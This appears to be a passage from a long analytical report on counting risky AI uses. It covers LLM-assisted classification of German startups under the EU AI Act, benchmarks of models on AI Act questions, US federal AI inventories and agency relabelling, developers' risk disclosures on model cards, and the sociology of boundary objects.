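An OpenAI model with web search read the startups' websites and described 2,451 uses, about four per startup. Each description included details such as the use's purpose, sector, kind of data and effect on individuals. Five language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Mistral Large) then classified every use, following the same instructions, which the institute's lawyers and AI specialists had written. Newer models have since overtaken all five. A program chose the most common label for each use, or the lower-risk label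 in a tie.

Two reviewers independently checked the models' label. If both accepted the label, it became final. If either objected, they discussed the case and chose the class they found most reasonable. The institute then recorded each startup under its riskiest use, so a firm with three harmless products and one that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk.

The reviewers couldn't classify 69 startups. One sold software that predicts how batteries will behave, which could perform a safety function depending on where a customer installs it. Another sold software that tracks people's movements in video, and the reviewers couldn't tell from its website whether the software could also identify them. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 (26.3%) had transparency duties only, and 270 (48.3%) were low-risk. The reviewers found no banned uses, though companies rarely advertise those.

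High-risk startups were concentrated in health, transport and human resources. The shares were broadly similar across the five federal states with the most startups. Among 111 firms building on generative AI, 59% had transparency duties and about 13% were high-risk.

### How well the models matched the reviewers

The institute compared the models' combined label with the reviewers' final one for each startup:

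| Reviewers' final label | Models: high-risk | Models: transparency duties | Models: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The labels match on the diagonal, for 142 + 140 + 219 = 501 startups, or 89.6%. The institute doesn't report kappa, but the table contains everything needed to work it out. Chance agreement is:

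p_e = (142 × 197 + 147 × 142 + 270 × 220) / 559² ≈ 0.346

Kappa is therefore (0.896 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346), or about 0.84.

The models put 57 startups in a higher risk tier than the reviewers did and only one in a lower tier. They marked 49 of the 270 low-risk startups (18%) as high-risk, and missed none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk. If the institute had published the models' labels without checking them, it would have reported that 35% of startups were high-risk instead of 25%. The difference matters to a small firm, since a study for the Commission estimated that compliance for one high-risk product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year.

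Classifying each startup by its riskiest use could explain much of the excess. If the models wrongly flagged 5% of harmless uses, and the errors were independent, a startup with four harmless uses would have a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of at least one false alarm, and so of being misclassified. That is almost exactly the error rate in the table.

The voting rule, by contrast, could hide high-risk uses. The program counted three kinds of high-risk label separately: one for regulated products, one for Annex III, and one for high-risk systems that also have transparency duties. If three of the five models each chose a different one of these and the other two chose low-risk, low-risk would win with two votes, even though most of the models had chosen a high-risk label. Combining the three kinds before counting the votes would have avoided this.

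### Why 89.6% is probably too high

The reviewers saw the machine's label, and possibly its written justification, before they gave their own. People tend to accept a suggested answer when it seems reasonable, and for many uses of AI two answers seem reasonable. The reviewers did overrule 58 labels, but their agreement with the models (a kappa of 0.84) was still far higher than the agreement between Hauer's experts (about 0.39 to 0.51), who worked without a suggestion. Part of the gap may come from fuller descriptions and a clearer final law, but some of it probably comes from seeing the label first.

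The finding that the models missed no high-risk startup is especially weak evidence. A reviewer could notice a miss only by rejecting the label on a use that a model had described as harmless. The institute also says in one place that the models labelled "600-plus" uses for the reviewers to check, and in another that there were 2,451 uses. If the reviewers saw only the use that the models rated riskiest for each startup, they would have missed any high-risk use among the others.

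Leaving out the 69 unresolved startups also raises accuracy, because they were the hardest cases. If the models had been wrong on all of them, accuracy would have been 501 of 628, or about 80%. The main finding, the high-risk share, would be 22.6% if all 69 were counted as low-risk and 33.6% if all were counted as high-risk.

The institute had also revised the models' instructions whenever an early check showed that the models kept misclassifying some type of use. This is sensible when the aim is to label a particular set of companies, but it makes the score weaker evidence of how the tool would do on new ones. The team says it chose not to use stronger methods because the work is exploratory.

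In a better test, two lawyers would classify a random sample of uses without seeing any machine label, and a few hundred uses would be enough. Researchers would report how well the lawyers agreed with each other before comparing either with the models. If the lawyers' kappa was 0.5, a model that reached 0.5 with each of them would be doing as well as a third lawyer.

### Is the Commission's estimate of 5% to 15% wrong?

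In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute concluded that this estimate doesn't apply to German startups, since 25.4% of them are high-risk.

The two figures count different things, however. The Commission's is a share of applications, and the institute's is a share of companies, each classified by its riskiest application. If 7% of uses were high-risk and every startup had four unrelated uses, 1 − 0.93⁴, or 25%, of startups would have at least one high-risk use. So a quarter of startups could be high-risk even if the Commission's range was right.

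A startup's uses are usually related. A company that makes diagnostic software may have four high-risk uses, so the true share of high-risk uses is probably above 7%. It is at least 5.8%, because each of the 142 high-risk startups must have at least one high-risk use and there are 2,451 uses in total. The institute could settle the question by publishing the reviewed tier of every use.

The earlier studies counted single systems or projects, so their figures are easier to compare with the Commission's. Hauer and colleagues found that 31% of projects were high-risk, but 98 of those 160 high-risk projects were medical devices. Without them, the share falls to 15% (62 of 416). The result depends heavily on how many medical projects were in the database, and the researchers warn that it isn't representative. At least 18% of the systems in appliedAI's 2023 sample were high-risk, but that sample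 had nearly as many systems for human resources as for marketing, which may not be true of real companies.

The institute's figure is probably too high for another reason. Its reviewers didn't consider whether any use qualified for the Article 6(3) exemption, because the Commission hadn't yet published its guidance. Some of the 142 startups may qualify, but the published figures don't show how many. The bar on profiling would exclude any that evaluate individuals.

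### Other tests of language models

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used GPT-4o to sort 36,793 harms reported in news articles into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository. They first labelled 300 of the harms by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs with a macro-averaged F1 of 0.90.

F1 combines two rates. Precision is the share of items given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving the label that received it:

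F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro average of 0.90 gives every category equal weight, however rare it is. Scores ranged from 0.76 for harms in how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, to 1.00 for failures of AI systems. The lowest-scoring domain also had the least news coverage, so its count is the least reliable. The test is also easier than classifying uses under a law, because a news story describes what went wrong, whereas a company's website describes what the product is supposed to do.

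Models have done less well on the AI Act's tiers, at least in the small test that Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, ran with a mid-sized model from Mistral. It could look up passages of the Act while it classified 339 invented scenarios:

| Tier | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Limited risk (transparency duties) | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
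| High-risk | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Prohibited | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

The model was nearly always right when it labeled a scenario "minimal", but it gave that label to only 29% of the scenarios that should have had it and put most of the rest in the limited tier. As with the startups, its typical mistake was to place a harmless use in too high a tier. Because the lowest tier has no definition, a coder has to rule out every other tier first.

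The answer key has its own faults. Another model wrote the scenarios, with their tiers, from prompts based on Davvetas and colleagues' reading of the law. They defined the limited tier partly by Article 10, which covers data quality, although that article applies to high-risk systems. Some of the confusion between the two lowest tiers may therefore come from the key. Davvetas and colleagues checked some scenarios by hand and say that legal experts still need to validate the set.

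*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) took its answer key from people instead. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each of 120 invented documentation excerpts from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with one article of the Act. Their alpha was 0.651. One excerpt on credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. Excluding two experts who leaned strongly in opposite directions would have raised alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept their ratings to avoid choosing data after the fact.

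Ten models rated the same excerpts. Their agreement with the experts' median ranged from 0.624 for OpenAI's o3-mini to 0.863 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a version of kappa that penalises near misses less. Taking the median of three ratings removes much of each expert's personal leaning, which makes it easier to match than another expert's ratings, so these scores don't show that the best model outperformed the lawyers. Marino and colleagues were testing judgements about compliance, made after someone had already decided that the system was high-risk.

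The most recent test has the clearest example of a questionable answer key. Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026), in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, put 110 questions about the AI Act to eight AI assistants, five of them built for regulatory work. The best ones met every requirement of the key on about nine questions in ten. The assistants did much worse when asked whether a system is high-risk if it only structures data or removes duplicates for a use listed in Annex III. The key required a clear "no". Most answers amounted to "not necessarily", and 45 of 48 judgements on this question were fails.

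"Not necessarily" is the better answer, because such a system cannot use the filter if it profiles people. The same thing happened with a question about software that detects patterns in past decisions, where 43 of 48 judgements were fails. A flat "no" is wrong there too, because such software can profile people, as it does with the recruiters in the Commission's example.

Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that these two results may partly reflect the preference of whoever wrote the questions. They also had a human reviewer check a sample of 50 judgements by the model that did the marking, and the reviewer agreed with all of them. Even so, on these two questions the marking consistently penalised the more accurate answer.

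## How do reporting and coding rules change the number of risky uses?

The coders in those studies gained nothing by choosing one tier over another, but hospitals can earn more by choosing a different code. Medicare, the US public health insurance program for older people, pays a hospital a fixed sum for each admission that depends on the patient's diagnosis group. Health economists call it upcoding when a hospital picks a better-paid group than the patient's condition justifies.

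Silverman and Skinner (2004), in *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership*, studied pneumonia and related lung infections, for which one billing group pays more than a closely related one. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the best-paid group rose by 10 percentage points at non-profit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit status. For-profit hospitals may have admitted somewhat sicker patients, but that is unlikely to explain such large differences.

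Two features of this case also apply to AI. The organisation that chooses the code is affected by the choice, and the line between neighbouring codes leaves room for judgement. But one would expect officials to code downwards, because agencies get no extra money for a high-impact use and the label brings testing, paperwork and appeals. AI uses are also harder to check. Medicare's auditors can reread a hospital's chart, including X-rays and laboratory results, and demand the money back. An outsider who doubts an agency's label usually has only a few sentences to go on.

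### Two growth rates from one inventory

The US federal inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses. Agencies marked 445 of them (12.3%) high-impact, and 215 of those belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's data file, has the same totals, although its agency rows add up to only 443 high-impact uses.

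Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* says the federal AI inventory grew by 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. Both calculations are correct, but they start from different versions of the previous year's list. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) had 37 agencies on 17 December 2024, and OMB had added four more by 23 January 2025.

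| | December 2024 version | January 2025 version | 2025 inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies | 37 | 41 | 41 |
| Uses | 1,757 | 2,133 | 3,611 |
| Uses flagged as risky | 227 | 351 | 445 |
| Share flagged | 12.9% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

The Departments of Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Credit Union Administration reported late. Their 376 uses account for the whole difference between the two 2024 totals, and all 124 of the additional flagged uses came from Justice. The growth rate of about 70% is therefore a better measure than the 105% figure, which compares a full list with one that lacked the Justice Department.

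The choice of baseline matters more for risky uses than for the total. Flagged uses nearly doubled when measured from the December version, and their share barely changed. They grew by only 27% when measured from the January version, and their share fell by a quarter. A reporter could therefore cite OMB for either "risky AI uses double" or "share of risky AI uses falls."

### What agencies have to list

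Part of the growth comes from changes in what agencies must report. Under OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), agencies left out research and development unless the AI was influencing decisions about individuals or had been approved to move into operation. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) kept an exemption for basic and applied research but requires agencies to list research aimed at producing a particular AI application for their own use.

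NASA's reported AI uses rose from 18 to 425. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its actual use had changed much, and attributed the jump to more comprehensive reporting that now included research. Without NASA, the government's total grew by about 51%. NASA's reporting also lowers the government's share of risky uses, because the agency labels only one of its 425 uses high-impact. Excluding NASA raises the 2025 share from 12.3% to 13.9%, so its reporting accounts for more than a third of the apparent fall since January 2025.

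The 2025 guidance also lets agencies report some commercial products in bulk. It lists 20 common kinds of use, including transcribing meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, writing code and unlocking phones with face recognition. An agency certifies that it has such a use and doesn't have to describe each instance unless the use is high-impact. The 2024 guidance had no such option for commercial products.

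This rule works against the NASA effect. Suppose a department has 100 uses, of which ten are high-impact and 40 are ordinary office tools. If it lists everything, 10% of its listed uses are high-impact. If it moves the office tools to the bulk form, the share rises to ten in 60, or 17%, even though its software hasn't changed.

Agencies apply the rule differently. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) reports no uses beyond commercial products and lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in bulk. The Department of Energy listed the same product individually for one of its laboratories and at first called it high-impact. According to Government Executive, Copilot tools appear in 102 individually listed uses.

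The bulk form also obscures how widely a tool is used. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had each given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, according to FedScoop. An agency can report the use of such a chatbot for drafting documents as a single line on the form, while a research prototype with two users gets its own entry.

Many of the 3,611 uses are also not in operation. AI Analytics counts 1,040 as deployed, 440 as pilots, 1,479 as still in development or purchase, and 314 as retired. The rest don't fit any of these four stages. Agencies have to report a retired use for one more year, so closing a project doesn't immediately reduce the total.

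### Incomplete and inaccurate lists

Even when the rules stay the same, agencies submit incomplete and inaccurate inventories. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the fiscal year 2022 inventories in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It found that 20 of 23 agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, but only five gave comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries. Some left out a use's stage of development, and two had listed uses that they later decided were not AI.

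NASA was one of the two agencies with the most uses in that audit, but it reported only 18 in 2024 and then 425 in 2025. These figures are unlikely to reflect its actual activity, since that would mean NASA abandoned nearly all its AI and then took it up again.

For *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), GAO checked 11 agencies' lists of AI uses for duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview of the number and types of uses. Reported uses at those agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. The ninefold increase in generative AI uses is probably mostly real, since office chatbots spread during the same period. A difference of a few percentage points in the share of risky uses is much weaker evidence of a real change.

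Missing risk labels also distort counts of high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact,'* the Department of Commerce left the high-impact field out of its list. The General Services Administration's list doesn't sort uses by risk. An analyst who counts the word "high-impact" will record zero for both agencies, the same as for the Department of the Interior, which states in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* that it has looked and has none.

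### Each agency applies the label to itself

Agencies decide for themselves which of their uses are high-impact, and their answers vary enormously. The 2024 figures here come from OMB's January version.

| Agency | Flagged in 2024 | High-impact in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 145 of 229 (63%) | 215 of 367 (59%) |
| Justice | 124 of 240 (52%) | 114 of 314 (36%) |
| Homeland Security | 34 of 183 (19%) | 55 of 238 (23%) |
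| Energy | 3 of 79 (4%) | 29 of 340 (9%) |
| Health and Human Services | 4 of 271 (1%) | 2 of 447 (0.4%) |
| NASA | 0 of 18 | 1 of 425 (0.2%) |

Much of this variation is legitimate. Veterans Affairs treats patients, and NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI remains in research because safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. The count at Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to explain, because the department runs Medicare and cares for unaccompanied migrant children. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that OMB's guidance had in effect created a category for HHS.

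All four uses that HHS had flagged in 2024 lost the label or dropped off the list. One reviewed reports about the safety of children whom the government had released to sponsors, and its 2024 entry included recommending which reports staff should read first. A very similar 2025 entry, under a new title, covers only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. HHS gave that narrow role as its reason for deciding that the use isn't high-impact.

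The two entries don't show whether the department removed the ranking function or only the sentence about it. If it removed the function, the risk fell, because a tool that only finds missing fields can't push an urgent report to the bottom of the pile. If it removed only the sentence, the children face the same risk as before.

The 2025 inventory separately labels uses like this one, which belong to a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact but which the agency has judged harmless enough to exempt. Adding these 110 uses to the 445 gives 555, or 15.4% of the total. That figure is useful as a count of uses in sensitive areas, but it isn't a corrected version of 12.3%, because some of the exemptions are surely right. It also can't be compared directly with the 16.5% for 2024, which left out uses that officials had exempted under the earlier rules.

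The usual reason for an exemption is that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security classified 51 of its 205 active uses as high-impact and exempted another 46. Without the exemptions, the high-impact share would have been 47% instead of 25%. One exempted tool helps immigration officers find people to arrest. The department argued that the tool only outputs addresses in a standard format. This is true of the output, but it gives little information about what officers do with the addresses.

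The phrase "a principal basis" isn't new. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow*, a critique of Homeland Security's 2024 list, quotes it from the Biden administration's definitions. The critique describes how the department first presumed that every immigration use affected rights, then withdrew many of those labels. It removed the label from a system that spots people crossing the border, on the grounds that an agent checks each alert. The critique argues that "a principal basis" need only be one important factor among several, but agencies have mostly read it as closer to the deciding factor.

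The Trump administration changed the trigger for the presumption. Under the 2024 memorandum, a listed use counted if the AI controlled or "significantly influenced" the outcome, whereas now the AI has to be a principal basis for it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI is part of a decision process. She is probably right, but that test would also flag many more uses, including some that hardly matter.

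### How much the new label changed

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) offers the best estimate so far of how the change of label affected the count. Researchers matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses that agencies had flagged in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight other matched uses gained it. Nine of the downgraded uses supported law enforcement at the Justice Department, including a tool that sorts incoming threats at FBI field offices. Agencies cited the principal-basis test for more than half of the downgrades.

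So among the same uses, the number with a risk label went from 207 to 183. Health statisticians have a name for this kind of figure, the comparability ratio. It is the number of cases that a category receives under the new rules divided by the number it received under the old ones, for the same set of cases:

C = 183 / 207 ≈ 0.88

If that ratio held for the whole 2024 inventory, it would have had about 310 flagged uses under the 2025 rules instead of 351. The increase to 445 would then be about 43% instead of 27%. On this estimate, stricter labelling made the increase in high-impact uses look smaller than it was.

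The estimate is rough. Brookings could match only 207 of the 351 flagged uses. Some of the other 144 (41%) had ended, and others had new names, like the HHS tool. An agency that rewrites a use to avoid a label may well rename it too, so the matched uses are likely the ones whose descriptions changed least, and the estimate may be too low. It may also be too high, because some of the 32 downgrades may reflect real changes to the software.

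### What agencies did at the deadline

By 3 April 2026, agencies had to make their high-impact uses meet the minimum practices or stop using them. An agency with an unfinished safety file could complete the file, shut the tool down, or change the entry so that the requirement no longer applied. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found examples of all three.

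Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to development or into retirement. The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled a records management system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for the two Copilot products at its Oak Ridge laboratory. These relabellings may have been corrections, even though the timing looks bad, because a deadline also makes people read the definition properly for the first time, and an office assistant like Copilot was an odd thing to call high-impact.

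Homeland Security posted its revised list in July, three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), its border agency downgraded a mobile identity check for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safety information it had already entered. Its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, moved a licence plate reader that had been operating since September 2025 from deployed back to pilot, a status that can exempt it from the minimum practices. ICE also listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as deployed since June 2025, though the public list had shown it as still in development during that year.

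Homeland Security raised an airport screening tool to high-impact. ICE retired a score that predicted which migrants would abscond and an AI tool that scored job applicants' résumés. These retirements removed a risk to people, while moving the plate reader back to pilot removed only a requirement. Each of these three changes lowers the yearly total of deployed high-impact uses by one.

New guidance on the rules will affect the next count. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, published *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. OPM advises that résumé screening is generally not high-impact if the AI extracts and summarises an applicant's documents and an official independently reviews the originals before deciding. If officials simply approve the AI's output, the use remains high-impact. The memo isn't binding, and each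 agency still has to document its own conclusion.

The advice should leave a federal hospital's document-ranking tool for hiring in the high-impact category, because nobody reads the applications below the top thirty. But an official filling in the inventory describes the workflow as the hiring department wrote it down, and that version probably includes a review of every file. If agencies use the memo to drop the high-impact label from hiring tools, the next inventory could list fewer high-impact hiring uses even though recruiters work exactly as before.

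### Who writes the risks down

Government lists contain only what officials choose to record about their own departments. Developers and researchers also write down risks, and notice different ones. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks each group named with harms in reported incidents.

The developers' view came from Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Many models there come with a model card, a short document that describes the model and its limits. Of the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024, 64,116 had a section on risks or limitations, and in 52,983 of those the developer had left the template's instructions in place. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named an actual risk.

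OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the risks from the cards. It agreed with human readers 90% of the time on a sample of 50 cards. The team then removed duplicates and near-duplicates, first with software and then by hand, which left 2,863 distinct risks. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and agreed with human coders on 84% of a sample of 50.

For the researchers' view the team took 967 risks from the MIT repository itself. For harms that had happened, it took 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. The shares differ widely in five of the domains:

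| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

The other two domains (discrimination and toxicity, and failures of the AI system itself) make up 81% of the risks developers mention and 51% of the incidents. Developers write about problems they can see when they test a model, such as biased outputs or texts too long for it to process, and rarely foresee fraud. One video model's card warns that the model "outputs realistic faces", but this gives little hint of the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

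Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook misuse and misinformation. The evidence is strong for developers, at least on misuse. It is weaker for researchers, partly because people assigned the MIT risks to domains by hand, while GPT-4o assigned the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the MIT risks, it disagreed with the human coders on 17% of them. Its errors were most common in malicious use (32) and misinformation (26), each about 3% of the 967 risks. The gaps between researchers and incidents in these domains are five and seven percentage points, so the change of coder could account for a good part of them, though not all.

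The three sources also count different things. The incident figures count news events, the MIT figures count entries in published frameworks, and the developers' figures count every mention on every card, including text copied from one model's card to another's. Copying probably doesn't explain why developers stress bias, since the catalog of distinct risks has the same leading shares. But a developer can cover any number of scams by writing "could be misused" once, while each scam reported in a newspaper adds another incident, so a risk's low share of mentions may mean only that it takes few words to state.

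The catalog also contains little information about uses. Developers who upload a language model don't know whether a hospital or a marketing team will download it, so they can't identify on its card the people it might harm. Rao and colleagues list end users, affected communities, civil society groups and specialists in fields such as health and finance among the perspectives that none of their three sources covers well.

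Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of distinct risks that the team extracted from cards rose from 474 to 3,588, while the share of cards with any risk section fell from 17% to 14%. Mentions of malicious use quadrupled as a share of the total, which Rao and colleagues link to the spread of models that handle images and sound as well as text. If they are right, the increase partly reflects a change in risk, because people are uploading different kinds of models, but the cards alone aren't enough to confirm this.

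### Telling a change in risk from a change in recording

The number of high-impact uses in an inventory is the product of four quantities:

H = U × r × q × c

The number of uses reported as high-impact is H = U × r × q × c, where U is the number of AI uses that exist, r is the share of them that agencies list, q is the share of listed uses that meet the definition, and c is the share of those that officials label correctly. (The formula ignores harmless uses that officials label high-impact by mistake, like the office assistant at Oak Ridge.) Between OMB's January 2025 version and the 2025 inventory, H rose by 27%. New tools change U and may change q. NASA's reporting of research changed r, and it also changed q because those uses were mostly harmless. If agencies read the principal-basis test too narrowly, the test changed c. Someone who sees only H can't tell how much each of these changes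 contributed.

The simplest way to follow an AI use through changes of name and label is to give it a permanent number. OMB already requires one, but Brookings found that not every agency maintains them, and the 2025 guidance lets agencies delete the column from their public lists. Keeping the numbers in those lists, along with dated copies of each version, would have shown whether the 144 unmatched uses had ended or only changed their names. For now, the public learns about changes like those at Homeland Security mainly when a reporter has kept the old file.

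When the definition changes, officials can code one year's uses under both versions. The US National Center for Health Statistics did this with 1996 deaths when the country moved to a new revision of the International Classification of Diseases, so that it could distinguish changes in disease from changes in coding. OMB could have asked agencies for both labels in 2025, which would have added one field to a form that already has more than twenty.

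To estimate c, reviewers from outside the agency would have to label a random sample of entries without seeing the agency's answer. They would also have to see the software's instructions and watch how staff use it, because the HHS case shows that a two-sentence public description isn't enough to tell whether a tool still ranks anything. A sample of 200 that included exempted and unlabelled uses would be enough to show whether agencies miss a twentieth of their high-impact uses or half.

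An unreported AI use, unlike a death with a garbage code, leaves no entry to examine, so finding one requires records kept for another purpose. The use may still have left a contract, a software licence or a security approval. An auditor could start from those records and check how many of the uses they document appear in the inventory.

None of this measures harm, because the inventory counts each use once, however many people it affects. The Labor Department's only high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents, counts the same as an ICE app that agents use to identify people from photographs. To learn whether risk is rising, one would need to know how many people each use affects, how often it errs, and how many decisions officials reverse on appeal. Data on reversals will be scarce for some time. AI Analytics found an established appeal process for only 16 of the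 445 high-impact uses, though many of the others are not yet deployed, so agencies didn't have to answer the question for them. For the hiring department, the useful number would be how many applicants the ranking kept from reaching a human reader, but the inventory doesn't collect it.

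## Can one taxonomy serve regulators, companies and researchers at once?

Several groups already use the US federal inventory for different purposes. Agencies fill it in because OMB requires it, GAO audits it for Congress, Brookings traces labels from one year to the next, and reporters look up the tools that immigration officers use. They do this without agreeing on how much AI must contribute to a decision for the use to count as high-impact. Sociologists developed the idea of boundary objects by studying a much older arrangement of this kind at Berkeley's zoology museum.

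### How a museum worked without consensus

Annie Alexander, heir to a Hawaiian shipping and sugar fortune, founded the museum in 1908 and hired the biologist Joseph Grinnell to run it. Star and Griesemer found that the people it depended on wanted different things. Alexander wanted a record of California's animals before farms and towns replaced them. Grinnell wanted data for a theory about how changing environments drive evolution. The university wanted money and prestige. Amateur collectors enjoyed the expeditions and hoped scientists would take them seriously, while trappers mostly wanted cash. Alexander complained that it was nearly impossible to persuade a trapper not to hit an animal on the head, which broke skulls the museum needed.

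Grinnell dealt with this partly by standardising methods. Collectors had to record where, when and in what habitat they caught each animal, in a notebook with a set format. The rules covered how to do the work but not why, so an amateur who knew nothing about evolution could still supply usable data.

The groups also relied on boundary objects, which are loosely structured when several groups use them together and tightly structured when one group uses them alone. One example is the outline of California, which collectors filled in with trails and campsites, and biologists with shaded ecological zones. Both maps had the same state border, so the two groups could discuss the same places.

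Star and Griesemer describe four kinds of boundary object. The last column suggests where one might look for each among AI taxonomies.

| Kind | At the museum | Candidate for AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| Repository: an indexed collection from which each group takes what it needs | The specimens | The MIT AI Risk Repository |
| Ideal type: a description vague enough to fit many cases | The idea of a species | "High-risk" |
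| Coincident boundaries: one outline with different contents | The map of California | "Employment", which nearly every scheme includes and fills differently |
| Standardised form | The collector's notebook | An entry in the federal inventory or the EU database |

The museum's records contain much more about Alexander and Grinnell than about the trappers, and Star and Griesemer acknowledge that their account leans towards the managers. Research on AI taxonomies has a similar bias, because its authors are designers rather than people such as rejected job applicants.

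### What the term doesn't cover

Scholars later applied the term "boundary object" to almost anything that people interpret differently. Star (2010), in *This is Not a Boundary Object*, objected that flexible interpretation was only one of three components. The work the groups need to do must also shape the object, and the groups must move between a loose common version and precise local ones. Star's counterexample was the American flag. According to Stoytcheva, in *The American flag in context*, Star thought it uninteresting to call the flag a boundary object merely because people see different things in it. According to the blog Reading Sociology (2011), Star found the term most helpful where some formal organisation connects the users and they actively work together.

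By this standard, the phrase "high-risk" is more like the flag, since people can use it without working together. An entry in the EU database is a better candidate, because a provider writes it, a customer can check it before buying, and an authority can use it to decide whom to investigate. But the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody knows yet whether people will use the entries this way.

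The federal inventory comes closer to being a boundary object. Each agency keeps detailed files on its own tools and shares a short, labeled description of each. But agencies are required to take part, and Star and Griesemer contrast boundary objects with coercion and with one group imposing its representation on the others. Some agencies have also rewritten entries in ways that removed a duty, and it is hard to describe those changes as cooperation.

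Boundary objects may be poorly suited to law anyway. Star, quoted by Moore, observes that administrators and regulators often try to standardise the loose and precise versions of such objects and make them equivalent. The Commission's long guidelines on high-risk classification do this. Officials have little choice, because it would be unfair to fine a company for misapplying a category that everyone may interpret in their own way.

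### Schemes that help people talk, and schemes that expose them

The library scholars Albrechtsen and Jacob (1998), in *The Dynamics of Classification Systems as Boundary Objects for Cooperation*, think a whole classification scheme can be a boundary object, and that designers should aim for this. Their example is a vocabulary for HIV/AIDS that clinical researchers, nutritionists, psychotherapists, practitioners of alternative medicine, patients and carers could all use. Its designers left out the names of specific drugs so that each community could add its own. Their opposite example is DSM-IV, the American Psychiatric Association's 1994 manual of mental disorders. They argue that psychiatrists used dialogue in drafting it to push aside competing professions such as psychology.

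The HIV/AIDS vocabulary appears sensibly designed, but people could still ignore it. Bowker and Star's study of the Nursing Interventions Classification shows more about what happens when a workplace uses a scheme. Nurses and researchers at the University of Iowa developed the classification because hospital records barely mentioned nursing, and hospitals often included its cost in the price of the room. It names tasks from wound care to using humour with patients. Nurses could then show what they did and ask for money to do it, and researchers could compare hospitals.

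A hospital manager could use the same list to time nurses, or to give some of their tasks to lower-paid staff. Bowker and Star describe a tension between making work comparable, making it visible, and leaving nurses in control of it. More detail helps with comparison and visibility but leaves less to a nurse's judgement. The scheme eases this tension by standardising only the name and definition of each task, while nurses choose the activities to suit the patient.

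The same tension affects inventories of AI uses. Nurses had something to gain from an accurate list, but an agency that describes a tool fully may get a high-impact label, a deadline and questions from reporters. The resulting descriptions are short and careful, and researchers have to work with them. A scheme that regulators use for control therefore tends to give researchers worse data, even if both groups agree on every definition. Statistical offices face a similar problem and often promise not to pass individual answers to tax inspectors, but a regulator can't make that kind of promise about its own inventory.

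### Who uses one AI taxonomy for different purposes?

The best evidence on reuse concerns AIRO and VAIR, two vocabularies for describing AI uses and their risks. Most works that cite them don't reuse them. Golpayegani and colleagues counted 14 works that reused the VAIR paper's reading of the AI Act, mainly its five questions about an AI use, compared with eight that reused the vocabulary itself.

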